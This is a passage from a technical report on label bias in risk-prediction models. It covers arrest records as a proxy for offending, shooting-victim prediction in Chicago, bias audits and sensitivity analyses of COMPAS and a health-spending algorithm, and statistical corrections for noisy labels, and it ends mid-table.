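Estimating how often police misidentify victims as perpetrators requires evidence from outside the arrest file. One way is to have trained reviewers decide who was the main aggressor in a random sample of incidents, using statements, medical evidence and the history of calls, without seeing whom the police named. The sample should include cases in which police arrested both people, and the results should be reported separately for men and women. Counting dropped charges is a poor substitute because prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people and some victims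 plead guilty. A rate measured in one police force may not apply to another with different training or rules about when officers must make an arrest.

Any model that uses arrests for domestic violence as a label or an input is exposed to this error. Chicago's later models, which were deployed, used arrests for violence as an input whether or not a conviction followed, so a mistaken arrest for domestic assault could have affected a victim's score. Their label concerned shootings, so domestic cases would have affected it less.

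The risk is more direct for tools designed for domestic abuse. Setchi and colleagues mention OXDOV, which estimates risk among people arrested for domestic violence, but do not say whether any agency uses it. If police mistake the victim for the abuser and arrest them, such a tool would score the victim and might not score the abuser. According to Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Avon and Somerset Police in England created at least 23 models, including one for the risk of becoming a victim of domestic abuse. If such a model were trained on records with the roles reversed, it could direct protection to abusers and away from the people they abuse.

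Records of calls to an address need even more care, because a call alone does not show which resident was violent. Setchi and colleagues left out domestic callouts, citing ethical considerations and limited resources, but suggested that future work should examine their value. Before using a callout to predict what an individual will do, a developer would have to establish that person's role in the incident.

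### When a combined label is reasonable

One argument for a combined label is that many people at risk of being shot are also at risk of shooting somebody. Saunders and colleagues refer to a large overlap between victims and offenders. Heller and colleagues found that people with a high predicted risk of being shot were also arrested for shootings at a much higher rate. The same services, such as mentoring or life coaching, might help people in both roles. Shootings are also rare, so counting both roles gives a model more positive cases to learn from.

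This is a good argument if everybody on the list gets the same voluntary offer. The two men who each scored 10.9% would both be invited to join the programme, and confusing them would do little harm. But police and prosecutors should respond differently to each man, so the argument is a bad one if they can see the list.

The overlap also doesn't make the two risks interchangeable. A group can have high rates of both while its members differ widely, and Heller and colleagues state that their results give no basis for treating a risk of being shot as a risk of shooting. A city that wants to reach both kinds of people can estimate the risks separately and make the offer to anyone at high risk of either. However, there is no good label for shooters, because police arrest so few of them.

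### Predicting who will be shot

Heller and colleagues avoid that difficulty by predicting only whether a person will be shot, so that a city can offer services to the people most at risk. Their label is a shooting injury or death reported to Chicago police within 18 months, excluding suicides and shootings by police officers. They deliberately do not use arrest as the label.

The label is much more complete than an arrest record, because most people with gunshot wounds seek medical care and Illinois requires health care providers to report firearm injuries to the police. The researchers also checked for missing cases by comparing fatality rates. Nationally, an estimated 22% to 26% of gun assaults are fatal, compared with 16% to 18% of the shootings that Chicago police recorded. If the police were missing many non-fatal shootings, the Chicago rate should be higher than the national one. The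 lower rate is reassuring, assuming that shootings in Chicago are about as deadly as elsewhere.

The data came from 12.7 million police records of arrests and victimisations between 1999 and 2019. The model scored people with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months, including some victims who had never been arrested, whom Chicago's own later models did not score. It used 1,406 inputs, including a person's age, sex, race, past arrests and victimisations, and those of people connected to them through earlier incidents. The model consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees added one at a time, each reducing the errors left by those before it.

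The researchers split the data by time because, if they had set aside a random group of people, information about that group could have leaked into training through the records of their associates. They trained the model on two earlier periods, tuned its settings on a third, and tested it on 327,127 people over the 18 months from April 2018.

Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 64 (12.8%) were shot, compared with 0.7% of everyone with a prediction and about 0.1% of the city as a whole. The researchers estimate that a service that halved the risk for those 500 people would be worth up to $134,400 per person. This value is hypothetical because, as they acknowledge, there is little evidence on which services reduce shootings in this group.

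Because the label was reliable, the researchers could check whether the scores were right for each racial group, which is impossible with arrests. Black people's average predicted risk was about three times that of other groups, and it matched how often they were actually shot. At the very top of the range, the scores slightly understated the risk for Black people and overstated it for white and Hispanic people. The predicted victims also had nearly the same racial make-up as the actual victims who had predictions.

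This was true even though the inputs included arrests, which may reflect biased policing. If the label measures shootings well, a model can learn how well an arrest predicts someone's risk of being shot. Removing people's own arrest histories took about two percentage points off the share of high-scoring people who were shot, so the arrests contained useful information. Removing race made almost no difference to overall accuracy or to calibration by race.

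The model's scores were accurate, but it covered some groups of victims better than others. A third of the people who were shot had too little recent contact with police to receive a prediction. The model covered 74% of Black male victims but only about half or fewer of the victims in other groups. The 3,381 people with the highest scores, as many as were shot in the city, were overwhelmingly Black men and included almost no women. Older Black men were underrepresented among them, even though they were the largest group of victims. The researchers suggest that shootings linked to domestic violence may be harder to predict from police data, which would help explain why the model missed women, but they couldn't test this because they had no information on the circumstances of each shooting.

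Of the 500 people at the top of the list, 436 were not shot. An unnecessary offer of mentoring costs money and takes a place somebody else could have used, but an unnecessary police visit can do much more harm. This is one reason Heller and colleagues advise against using the scores to target policing.

Their choice of label does not ensure that people follow that advice. Version 1.0 of the Strategic Subjects List also predicted victims, and police used it to look for suspects. A related model has helped select men for READI Chicago, an experimental programme that offers social services to people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Community organisations make the offers, participation is voluntary, and the programme does not share information about the selected men with law enforcement.

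## Auditing a model for bias when the true outcome is not observed

An audit for group bias usually checks whether people with the same score have the same outcome rate regardless of group. A tool can pass this check when the outcome is measured by rearrest, even if people with the same score offend at different rates in different groups.

### Why an ordinary audit can pass a biased model

Even a modest difference in detection is enough to hide bias from an audit. Suppose that in one score band police rearrest 40% of the people in each of two groups. If they make no false arrests (f = 0) but detect 80% of reoffenders in group 1 and 90% in group 2, the true reoffending rates are 0.40/0.80 = 50% and 0.40/0.90 = 44.4%. The audit passes the tool because the rearrest rates match, but the tool understates group 1's risk relative to group 2's.

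The same audit would find bias in a tool that estimated the risks correctly. If people from both groups in a band have a true risk of 50%, police will rearrest 40% of those from group 1 and 45% of those from group 2. The auditor would conclude that the tool overstates group 1's risk, and a developer who corrected for this would introduce a bias.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, produced both failures in an experiment where they knew the correct labels. They trained models on segmentation, the task of deciding which pixels of an image belong to an object, using photographs of faces with outlines called masks. To imitate annotators who draw one group too tightly, they shrank some of the women's masks and left the men's unchanged. They scored each model by the area where its mask overlapped the reference mask, as a percentage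 of the area that either mask covered. The table shows how far women's scores fell below men's.

| Share of women's masks shrunk | Gap measured against the faulty masks | Gap measured against correct masks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | about 2.6 | 21.0 |

The true gap tripled between the first row and the second, but an auditor with only the faulty masks would have seen the model become slightly fairer. This is probably because the model can't predict which women's masks are shrunken when only half of them are, so its output fails to match many of them. When all of them are shrunken, the model learns to draw women's faces too small, and it scores well because the test masks are too small as well.

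The researchers also built a model that learns each group's annotation style separately and then draws every mask in the style used for men. When half of the women's masks had been shrunk, this model cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. The gap measured against the faulty masks rose slightly, to 12.0, so an ordinary audit would have rejected the model even though it reduced the true gap.

Searching the training data for bad labels can reveal some label bias, but it is least reliable when the bias is most consistent. Parikh and colleagues flagged pixels where a model confidently disagreed with the mask. For women, the flagged share rose from 3.1% when no masks were shrunk to 15.0% when half were, but the signal weakened when every mask was wrong. These errors were mostly artificial, and their sizes are not evidence about risk scores, but a model trained on arrests can likewise score well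 by learning the label's errors.

### Comparing the score with a better measure of the target

The best remedy is to test the score against a measure closer to the target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this for the spending model discussed earlier, which selects patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the US each year.

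The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. The model did not use race as an input, and its label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

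The model looked fair when tested against that label. At the median score, costs were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

But the researchers also had medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure, for example, was 5.7 mmHg higher.

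The gap arises because spending on Black patients is $1,801 a year lower for people with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other causes, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore understate Black patients' needs.

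To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the result that the paper's abstract gives, but it comes from reallocating places using patients' actual health, which no model knows in advance. Training new models on different labels, with the same method and without race, had a smaller effect:

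| Training label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group but made the model worse at finding expensive patients. That loss matters if the programme exists to save money, and the researchers accept that predicting spending is a reasonable choice for that purpose. A hospital that really wanted to predict spending could fairly call the original model unbiased, but the model's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs.

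The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is unusually good evidence that changing the label can fix most of a bias, because it comes from a national dataset and the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

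Doctors' review of the scores raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled only slightly, to 19.2% from the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Finding how much label error would overturn a result

Without a better measure of the outcome, an auditor can still calculate how large the label error would have to be to change a finding, then judge whether an error of that size is plausible. Fogliato and colleagues developed a version of this method, called sensitivity analysis, for risk scores.

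The parameter α is the share of a group's members who reoffended but have no recorded rearrest. If police rearrested 40% of a group and another 10% reoffended unnoticed, α is 0.10 and the detection rate s is 0.40/0.50 = 80%. The method sets f to zero. It also assumes that the labels for Black defendants are correct, so α measures the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants. The paper's supplement drops the assumption about Black defendants, but the auditor then needs a plausible range of α for each group.

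The method assumes nothing about who the hidden reoffenders are. Some of them, a share α₁ of the group, had high-risk scores, and the rest, α₀, had low-risk scores. The true error rates are then:

false positive rate = (share with a high score and no rearrest − α₁) / (share with no rearrest − α)

false negative rate = (share with a low score and a rearrest + α₀) / (share with a rearrest + α)

The false positive rate is the proportion of non-reoffenders with high scores, and the false negative rate is the proportion of reoffenders with low scores. In the COMPAS data, with rearrest as the measure of reoffending, these rates were 23% and 48% for white defendants. An invented example with the same rates has 1,000 white defendants. Police rearrest 400 of them, of whom 208 had high scores. Of the 600 who are not rearrested, 138 had high scores. The auditor then supposes that 100 of these 600 did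 reoffend.

| Scores of the 100 hidden reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | High-scoring people who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None hidden (as observed) | 138/600 = 23% | 192/400 = 48% | 208/346 = 60% |
| All high | 38/500 = 8% | 192/500 = 38% | 308/346 = 89% |
| All low | 138/500 = 28% | 292/500 = 58% | 208/346 = 60% |
| 35 high, 65 low | 103/500 = 21% | 257/500 = 51% | 243/346 = 70% |

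ProPublica objected that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. A common reply is that these gaps merely reflect different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by setting α to 0.12, which makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. For most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders, the gaps grew.

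Under their assumptions, hidden reoffending cannot narrow both gaps at once. For white defendants, the true false positive rate is above 23% only if fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders had high scores, and the true false negative rate is below 48% only if more than 52% of them did. In the last row of the table, the share with high scores falls between those limits, so both gaps grow.

The claim that COMPAS is calibrated across races is also fragile. One test regresses rearrest on score and race, and the tool passes if race adds nothing significant. COMPAS passes for rearrest, but it could fail for reoffending if 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, depending on their scores. At about 7%, it would fail whatever their scores. If 40% of white defendants were rearrested, that 7% would mean that 85% of white reoffenders were rearrested.

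Another test compares the two groups' rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS passes comfortably (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden white reoffenders would make it fail if all of them had a score of 8. Even with hidden reoffenders limited to about a tenth of reoffenders at any score, 30 would be enough.

The Pennsylvania data led to the opposite initial finding. The researchers built their own tool from records of people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and tested it on 55,031 of them. The tool clearly overstated white people's risk of rearrest relative to Black people's. But it would be calibrated if, in addition to the 13,552 white people with a rearrest, there were 1,001 hidden white reoffenders with the right risk scores, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders. With α from 0.03 to 0.13 the tool might be calibrated, and with a larger α it might understate white people's risk. A developer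 who lowered white people's scores to match the rearrest data could therefore introduce a bias against Black people.

All these results assume that police miss more white reoffenders. The evidence on detection rates supports this assumption for drug offences. For robbery and assault, however, police arrest white offenders more often, so an audit based on violent rearrests should also add hidden reoffenders to the Black group.

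Like the AUC ranges for COMPAS, these bounds include unlikely extremes. An auditor can narrow them by assuming that s is constant within each group. Under this assumption, the false negative rate measured against rearrest is correct, and the reoffending rate among high-scoring people is the observed rate divided by s, or 60%/0.80 = 75% in the example. The assumption is hard to defend if patrols vary between neighbourhoods.

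α cannot be estimated reliably from the rearrest data either. Fogliato and colleagues tried two standard estimators on the COMPAS data. The first put the share of white reoffenders whom police missed at 12% to 18%, depending on the model, and the second put it at about 55%. Both estimators rely on unrealistic assumptions. The first assumes that some people are certain to reoffend, and the second assumes that everyone's risk is either 0 or 100%.

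### Using several proxies

A second proxy can sometimes expose the bias in the first, as chronic conditions did for spending. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) works out the assumptions this requires. Its check is the usual comparison of groups' outcome rates at the same score, whereas the discriminant-validity test compares how well a score predicts two outcomes.

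The conditions depend on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of the target. Arrest is an effect of offending. High blood pressure is a cause of stroke, so it could be a proxy for a stroke that has not happened yet.

| | Proxy is an effect of the target | Proxy is a cause of the target |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy is unbiased if | People with the same target outcome have the same chance of a positive proxy in every group | People with the same proxy value have the same chance of the target outcome in every group |
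| The model fails on an unbiased proxy | It also fails on the target | Inconclusive without further assumptions |
| The model passes on an unbiased proxy | Inconclusive without further assumptions | It also passes on the target |

For arrest, the condition in the first column means that s and f must be the same in every group. The analysis also assumes that the model's inputs affect arrest only through offending, which is false if the inputs include neighbourhood and police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. A pass can be inconclusive because a noisy proxy may hide a real difference between groups. If s and f are constant and s is greater than f, a large enough sample would reveal the difference, but the sample could have to be very large if the proxy's detection rate is low.

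Mhasawade and colleagues checked these rules on simulated data with a known target. A model trained on a biased proxy passed when they tested it on that proxy but failed on the target and on two unbiased proxies, though the failure looked smaller on the noisier one. When every available proxy was biased, even a model trained on the target failed on all of them, so an auditor would have rejected the correct model.

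Proxies that share an error can be even more misleading because they agree with each other. Suppose that courts convict half of the rearrested people in each group in the 40% score band. The reconviction rate is then 20% in both groups, which seems to confirm the rearrest result. But both labels depend on the same police detection rates, and true reoffending is still 50% in one group and 44.4% in the other. Adding charges or prison returns to the audit would not help. The method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and the paper does not establish how to identify a biased proxy without one.

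Treating a biased proxy as the truth can also make a model worse. One spending model was trained on the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. White patients had higher spending and fewer chronic conditions than Black patients with the same score. Adding race as an input made the two groups' spending about equal at each score, which would look like an improvement in an audit based on spending. But it widened the gap in chronic conditions.

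This reanalysis treats chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health. Its conclusion would still hold if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, because the true gap would then be larger than the measured one. A biased second proxy can still be useful if the auditor has good reason to think its error makes the measured bias too small.

### When group membership is also a guess

Many lenders and insurers do not record customers' race, sometimes because the law prohibits it, so auditors infer it from names and addresses. This inference adds measurement error that is separate from any error in the label.

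In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) measured the effect using 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and ZIP code. They then inferred race with a common method that combines first name, surname and location, and assigned each voter to the most likely group.

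| Race data used | Estimated Black–white premium gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 a month |
| Inferred race, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Inferred race, with actual premiums | $3.42 |

The middle row isolates the effect of putting people in the wrong group. Only 74% of the people the method classified as Black had reported being Black, and so had 11% of those it classified as white. Each inferred group's average therefore mixes the averages of several true groups, which brings the two inferred groups' averages closer together.

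With actual premiums, the inferred gap was larger than the true one because the method's mistakes were not random. The method tends to assign people the majority race of their area, and premiums also differ by area. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender and local poverty, income and unemployment, the inferred gap was still too large, at $2.27 compared with a true gap of $1.74.

In these data, premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, so location probably matters more than it would in a real insurer's records. The experiment still shows that an auditor cannot assume that using inferred race makes an estimate conservative. The auditor could measure the error by asking a sample of customers to report their race or by having a trusted third party link the data.

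### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge an audit only if its report names the target and the label, gives the assumed range of label error with the evidence for it, and states where the conclusion reverses. For the 40% score band, the main entries could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Any new offence within three years of release |
| Label | Rearrest within three years |
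| Group membership | Self-reported, or inferred, with the error rates of the method |
| Result against the label | 40% in both groups |
| Assumed label error | s between 80% and 90% in each group, f = 0 |
| Result against the target | Reoffending between 44.4% and 50% in each group, so a gap of up to 5.6 points in either direction |
| Reversal point | With s at 90% in group 2, the gap exceeds 3 points if s in group 1 is below about 84% |

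The limit of 3 points is a judgement about how large a gap matters, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the results. The range for s should come from evidence about the offences and places that the tool covers. The auditor can also repeat the calculation with some false arrests. If f is 2% in both groups, the 50% and 44.4% become 48.7% and 43.2%, so the gap hardly changes.

An audit that finds a gap should also report the reversal point, which is the ratio of detection rates at which the gap would change direction. For example, if police rearrested 40% of group 1 and 44% of group 2, and made no false arrests, the two groups would have the same reoffending rate if the detection rate in group 1 were about 91% of the rate in group 2. If the ratio were lower, group 1 would have the higher reoffending rate.

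## Correcting the label, the inputs or the model

A developer who finds label bias can change the label, the inputs or the way the model learns. Which change will work depends mostly on how much the developer knows about the error.

| What the developer has | What to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A better label for every case | Train on it | The new label has errors of its own |
| Reliable values of s and f | Correct the labels or the scores | The rates come from other people, places or years |
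| A validation sample | Estimate s and f from it | A small sample gives wide ranges |
| Only assumptions | Fit a measurement model, restrict the inputs, or do not build the model | The assumptions largely determine the answer |

A better label is the best option where one exists, as it did for the model that predicted medical spending. The other remedies are for developers who have to keep the proxy.

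### With known error rates

The earlier formula for the score, p′ = f + (s − f)p, can be solved for the true risk p. The developer can also apply the solution to each label before training:

corrected label = (Y′ − f) / (s − f)

The average of Y′ among people with inputs x is p′(x), so the average corrected label is (p′(x) − f)/(s − f), which equals p(x). A model trained on corrected labels with squared loss therefore converges on the true risk.

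Suppose 100 people have a score of 9%, with s = 45% and f = 0. Each of the nine rearrests gets a label of 1/0.45 = 2.22, and everyone else's label stays at 0. A label of 2.22 has no meaning for one person, but the nine labels add up to 20, so the corrected risk is 20%. If the developer wrongly assumes that s is 60%, each rearrest counts as 1.67 and the corrected risk is 15%. That is still closer to the true 20% than the original 9%, but assuming that s is 20% would overshoot and give 45%.

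If the error rates differ between groups, each group needs its own correction. Correcting the model's scores this way requires knowing the group of each person it scores, while correcting the training labels requires knowing group membership only for the training data. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using a protected characteristic such as race may in itself violate the legal doctrine of "no disparate treatment".

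Research on learning with noisy labels usually corrects the loss function instead. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the ordinary loss with the following, where ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the losses the prediction would have if the true outcome were 1 or 0:

loss when Y′ = 1: [(1 − f)ℓ(1) − (1 − s)ℓ(0)] / (s − f)  
loss when Y′ = 0: [sℓ(0) − fℓ(1)] / (s − f)

For someone who offended, the first line applies with probability s and the second with probability 1 − s, and the average is ℓ(1). For someone who did not offend, the average is ℓ(0). This is the same correction as before, because the weights on ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the corrected label and one minus the corrected label.

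*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even if the original loss never is. If a rearrest counts as 2.22, the logarithmic loss for that person falls without limit as the prediction approaches 100%. A model flexible enough to memorise individual cases will therefore push those predictions towards 100%. Training on the proxy and correcting the finished scores avoids this problem.

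Corrections also make estimates less precise, because dividing by s − f magnifies random error. Take 1,000 people with the same inputs and a true risk of 20%:

| Labels | Standard error of the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1.3 points |
| s = 0.45, f = 0 | 2.0 points |
| s = 0.12, f = 0.02 | 6.2 points |

In the last row, the developer would need about 24 times as many people to match the precision of correct labels. Mistakes about the rates also matter more here. If the developer sets f at 0.03 instead of 0.02, the estimated risk drops from 20% to 11%. Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound with a term proportional to 1/(s − f), so it also grows as s and f get closer.

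On one synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted. The researchers had flipped those labels at random with fixed probabilities, which makes the errors much easier to correct for than those in policing data.

### With a validation sample

A developer who does not know s and f can estimate them by obtaining a better measure of the target for a random sample of cases. The sample must include people with negative labels, because reviewers who check only arrests learn how many arrests were correct but nothing about the offenders whom police missed.

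Suppose a sample of 500 people contains 100 offenders, and police arrested 45 of them. The estimate of s is 45%, with a 95% range of roughly 35% to 55%. If f is zero, a score of 9% then corresponds to a true risk of 16% to 26%. Separate estimates for smaller groups would be even less certain, so a developer who suspects that detection varies by district should sample more people in each one.

With a larger sample, the developer can skip the rates and count how many people with a score near 9% had the target outcome. This also works when s varies with the inputs, but it corrects only the average at each score. It cannot distinguish between two people who have the same score but different true risks.

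### Why proxy data cannot separate low risk from low detection

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes needing to know the error rates as the main obstacle to using these corrections. Earlier methods either assumed the rates were known or estimated them, which required further assumptions, correct labels or several noisy labels per case.

If f is zero, a 9% score could result from 45% detection and 20% risk, or from 20% detection and 45% risk, and arrest data cannot distinguish between the two.

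An outside estimate of how common the target is can help. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats labels that miss positive cases as a special kind of noise, and relates them to methods that need the overall rate of the outcome instead of the error rate. If 9% of a population has a rearrest and a survey suggests that 20% offended, then s is 45% on average, but we can't tell from this average whether s is the same in every neighbourhood.

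Statisticians call a quantity "non-identified" if different values of it fit the data equally well. Mikhaeil and colleagues show what this means for the model of neighbourhoods and arrests discussed earlier, in which neighbourhood affects arrests directly (α) and also affects behaviour (β), which in turn affects arrests (γ). The total effect of neighbourhood on arrest is

α + βγ

and the data reveal only this total. If it is 0.5, perhaps policing accounts for all of it (α = 0.5, β = 0). Or perhaps α is 0.3, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, in which case neighbourhood has a substantial effect on behaviour. A developer has to choose between these using evidence from elsewhere.

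### Bayesian measurement models

Mikhaeil and colleagues deal with this by writing the assumptions into the model. They treat the true outcome as latent, which means it is estimated rather than observed. One equation relates the inputs to the latent outcome, and another, the measurement equation, relates the latent outcome to the proxy. The developer also supplies priors, which are probability distributions describing how plausible different values of the unknown quantities are before seeing the data. Software then finds the combinations of values that fit both the priors and the data. A developer who is unsure about detection can set wide priors, which produce wide ranges for the predicted risks.

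Their main example predicts diabetes from a US health survey. The survey asked people whether they had a diagnosis and also measured their blood sugar, so the researchers could train on diagnoses and test against actual disease. In the model, each person has a latent severity u, which depends on their inputs, and

diabetes if u ≥ 0  
diagnosis if u ≥ t + e

The threshold t is higher for people without health insurance, because the researchers assume they need worse symptoms before they get a diagnosis. The small random amount e allows for personal differences, such as how readily someone visits a doctor. The model has no false diagnoses, so f is zero.

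The diagnosis data cannot determine t, so the researchers chose it to match published estimates that about 14% of US adults have diabetes, and that 16% of insured and 29% of uninsured people with the disease are undiagnosed. The matching thresholds, on the log-odds scale, are about 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people. A fixed threshold also implies that detection improves with risk. For uninsured people, s rises from about 72% at a risk of 14% to 81% at a risk of 50%. This is plausible, since severe diabetes is harder to overlook, but it is an extra assumption.

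| | Diagnosis model without insurance status | Diagnosis model with insurance status | Measurement model | Model trained on actual disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| People predicted to have diabetes who have it | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Mean squared error | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The gain in accuracy is tiny, but the improvement in calibration matters more for deciding whom to test. Both diagnosis models underestimated risk, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. The measurement model's predictions were close to the true rates for both groups, but it had unusually good priors, from the same country and nearly the same years as the test data.

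The method also did well on simulated arrests, where it predicted behaviour better than either ordinary regression, whatever effect neighbourhood had. But the researchers had centred the priors for β and γ on the true values. When they centred either prior on a wrong value, accuracy fell, and a wrong value for β also produced errors that varied systematically with policing. Nobody knows the true values for real crime, but the method is still useful for a sensitivity analysis of β.

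### When the decision changes the outcome

A correction can also fail because the decision that a model informs affects the outcome, the label or both. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw a causal diagram in which a person's recorded inputs, along with information that only the decision-maker sees, influence the decision, and the decision influences both the target and its proxy. They use it to separate five problems:

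| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Rearrest differs from reoffending |
| Intervention effects | Tutoring prevents a pupil from failing |
| Selective labels | A court sees rearrests only among the defendants it released |
| Selection bias | Judges released some kinds of defendants more often than others |
| Confounding | A social worker acted on a phone call that the data omit, and the facts in it also affected the outcome |

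Only the first arises if the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when annotators label the content of a photograph. The framework also separates the measurement model, which relates the proxy to the target, from the prediction model. Testing on held-out proxy labels checks only the prediction model.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, offer a correction for cases where error rates depend on the decision. They re-analysed medical cost as a proxy for need and found very different rates for patients in the care programme:

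| Patients | Detection rate s | False-label rate f |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Not enrolled | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Enrolled | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The likely reason is that enrolled patients get closer supervision, which costs money whether or not they are very ill. Applying the overall rates to these patients can give impossible results. If 70% of a group of enrolled patients have high costs, the overall rates imply that 132% of them have high need, while the rates for enrolled patients imply 26%.

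The method trains a separate model for each possible decision. To predict what would happen without enrolment, it uses only patients who were not enrolled and applies the corrected loss with their values of s and f. Those patients may not resemble the whole population, so the method also gives each one the weight

(share of all patients not enrolled) / (this patient's estimated chance of not being enrolled)

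which counts patients more heavily if people like them usually enrolled. This works only if the inputs include everything that affected both enrolment and the outcome. It also assumes that error rates are constant among patients who received the same decision.

If s and f are unknown, the developer can use "anchors", which are assumptions about particular points on the line relating true risk to score. The lowest score equals f if somebody has no risk, and the highest score equals s if somebody is certain to have the outcome. A known average risk is a third anchor. Two suitable anchors are enough to solve for both rates.

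In simulations with 60,000 cases, the method was 73% to 75% accurate when the researchers supplied the true error rates, compared with 77% for a model trained on the target. When it had to estimate the rates, accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%, even though the anchors were exactly right. A model that accounted for the decision but ignored label error was more accurate in two of the five settings, so correcting for label error with estimated rates can be worse than not correcting for it.

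Wrong anchors caused further problems when Guerdan and colleagues ran tests on data from real people, including 12,994 participants in an Oregon health insurance lottery. They flipped some of the outcomes to create label error of a known size. It was reasonable to assume that somebody had no risk, but the highest estimated risk was only about 85%, and every version that assumed somebody was certain to have the outcome performed poorly. Developers could not normally discover this, because checking the anchor requires the true outcome.

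### Restricting the inputs to a rubric

If nobody can estimate the label error, a developer can try to withhold the inputs through which a model would learn it. Dropping an input can improve predictions of the target, but developers cannot tell from the theory which inputs to drop. In a study from May 2026, Isley and colleagues propose keeping only the inputs that experts consider relevant.

They tested this on the 1,112 master's applications described earlier, with the same artificial bias towards men. Working with admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures, 335 from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. A language model read each document and filled in the measures. The researchers call the result a rubric embedding. When early predictions differed sharply from the staff's judgement, they looked for relevant information missing from the list.

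Rubric embeddings contained much less information about gender than text embeddings did, with an AUC of 61.7% instead of 99.6%. At the largest bias, men's labels were five points above women's on average. The researchers' formula implies that changing an application's gender cues from female to male would then raise the text model's score by about 3.9 points. For the rubric model, the effect was close to zero at every level of bias. When each model selected its top-scoring 20% of applicants, the rubric model's group was the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

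One alternative, removing the gender cues, left gender fairly easy to guess. Another, orthogonalization, adjusts the embeddings so that none of their features correlates with gender. It pushed the selected group towards the gender mix of all applicants, even though the women may have been better qualified. A third, averaging the predictions for male and female versions of each application, guarantees that gender cues have no effect, but it selected far fewer women than the rubric did.

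The main comparison is biased towards the rubric, because the staff's scoring guide shaped both the rubric and the scores that the researchers treated as the truth. A second test partly avoids this problem by using first-year grades in core quantitative courses. The rubric model again selected better students than the text model, but this test covered only people who had enrolled.

The rubric gives much less protection against a bias that concerns something on it. The rubric included applicants' majors, so when the researchers rewarded economics, business and engineering majors, who were mostly men, the model could learn the unjustified reward directly. Changing the gender cues still had almost no effect, but the quality of the selected group fell as the reward grew, eventually below that of the text model's group. Neighbourhood would cause the same problem in a crime model if experts put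 it on the rubric.

### Fairness constraints computed on the proxy

Some developers leave the labels unchanged and constrain the model to treat groups equally. Demographic parity does not use the label, so label error cannot distort the constraint, although the model still learns from bad labels. Equalized odds compares error rates measured against the label, so a model that satisfies it on the proxy may not satisfy it on the target.

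Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom offend. Police make no false arrests and detect offenders at random within each group, but the detection rate differs between the groups.

| | Group 1 (s = 0.50) | Group 2 (s = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested people labelled high risk | 120 of 200 (60%) | 192 of 320 (60%) |
| Other people labelled high risk | 160 of 800 (20%) | 136 of 680 (20%) |
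| Offenders labelled high risk | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
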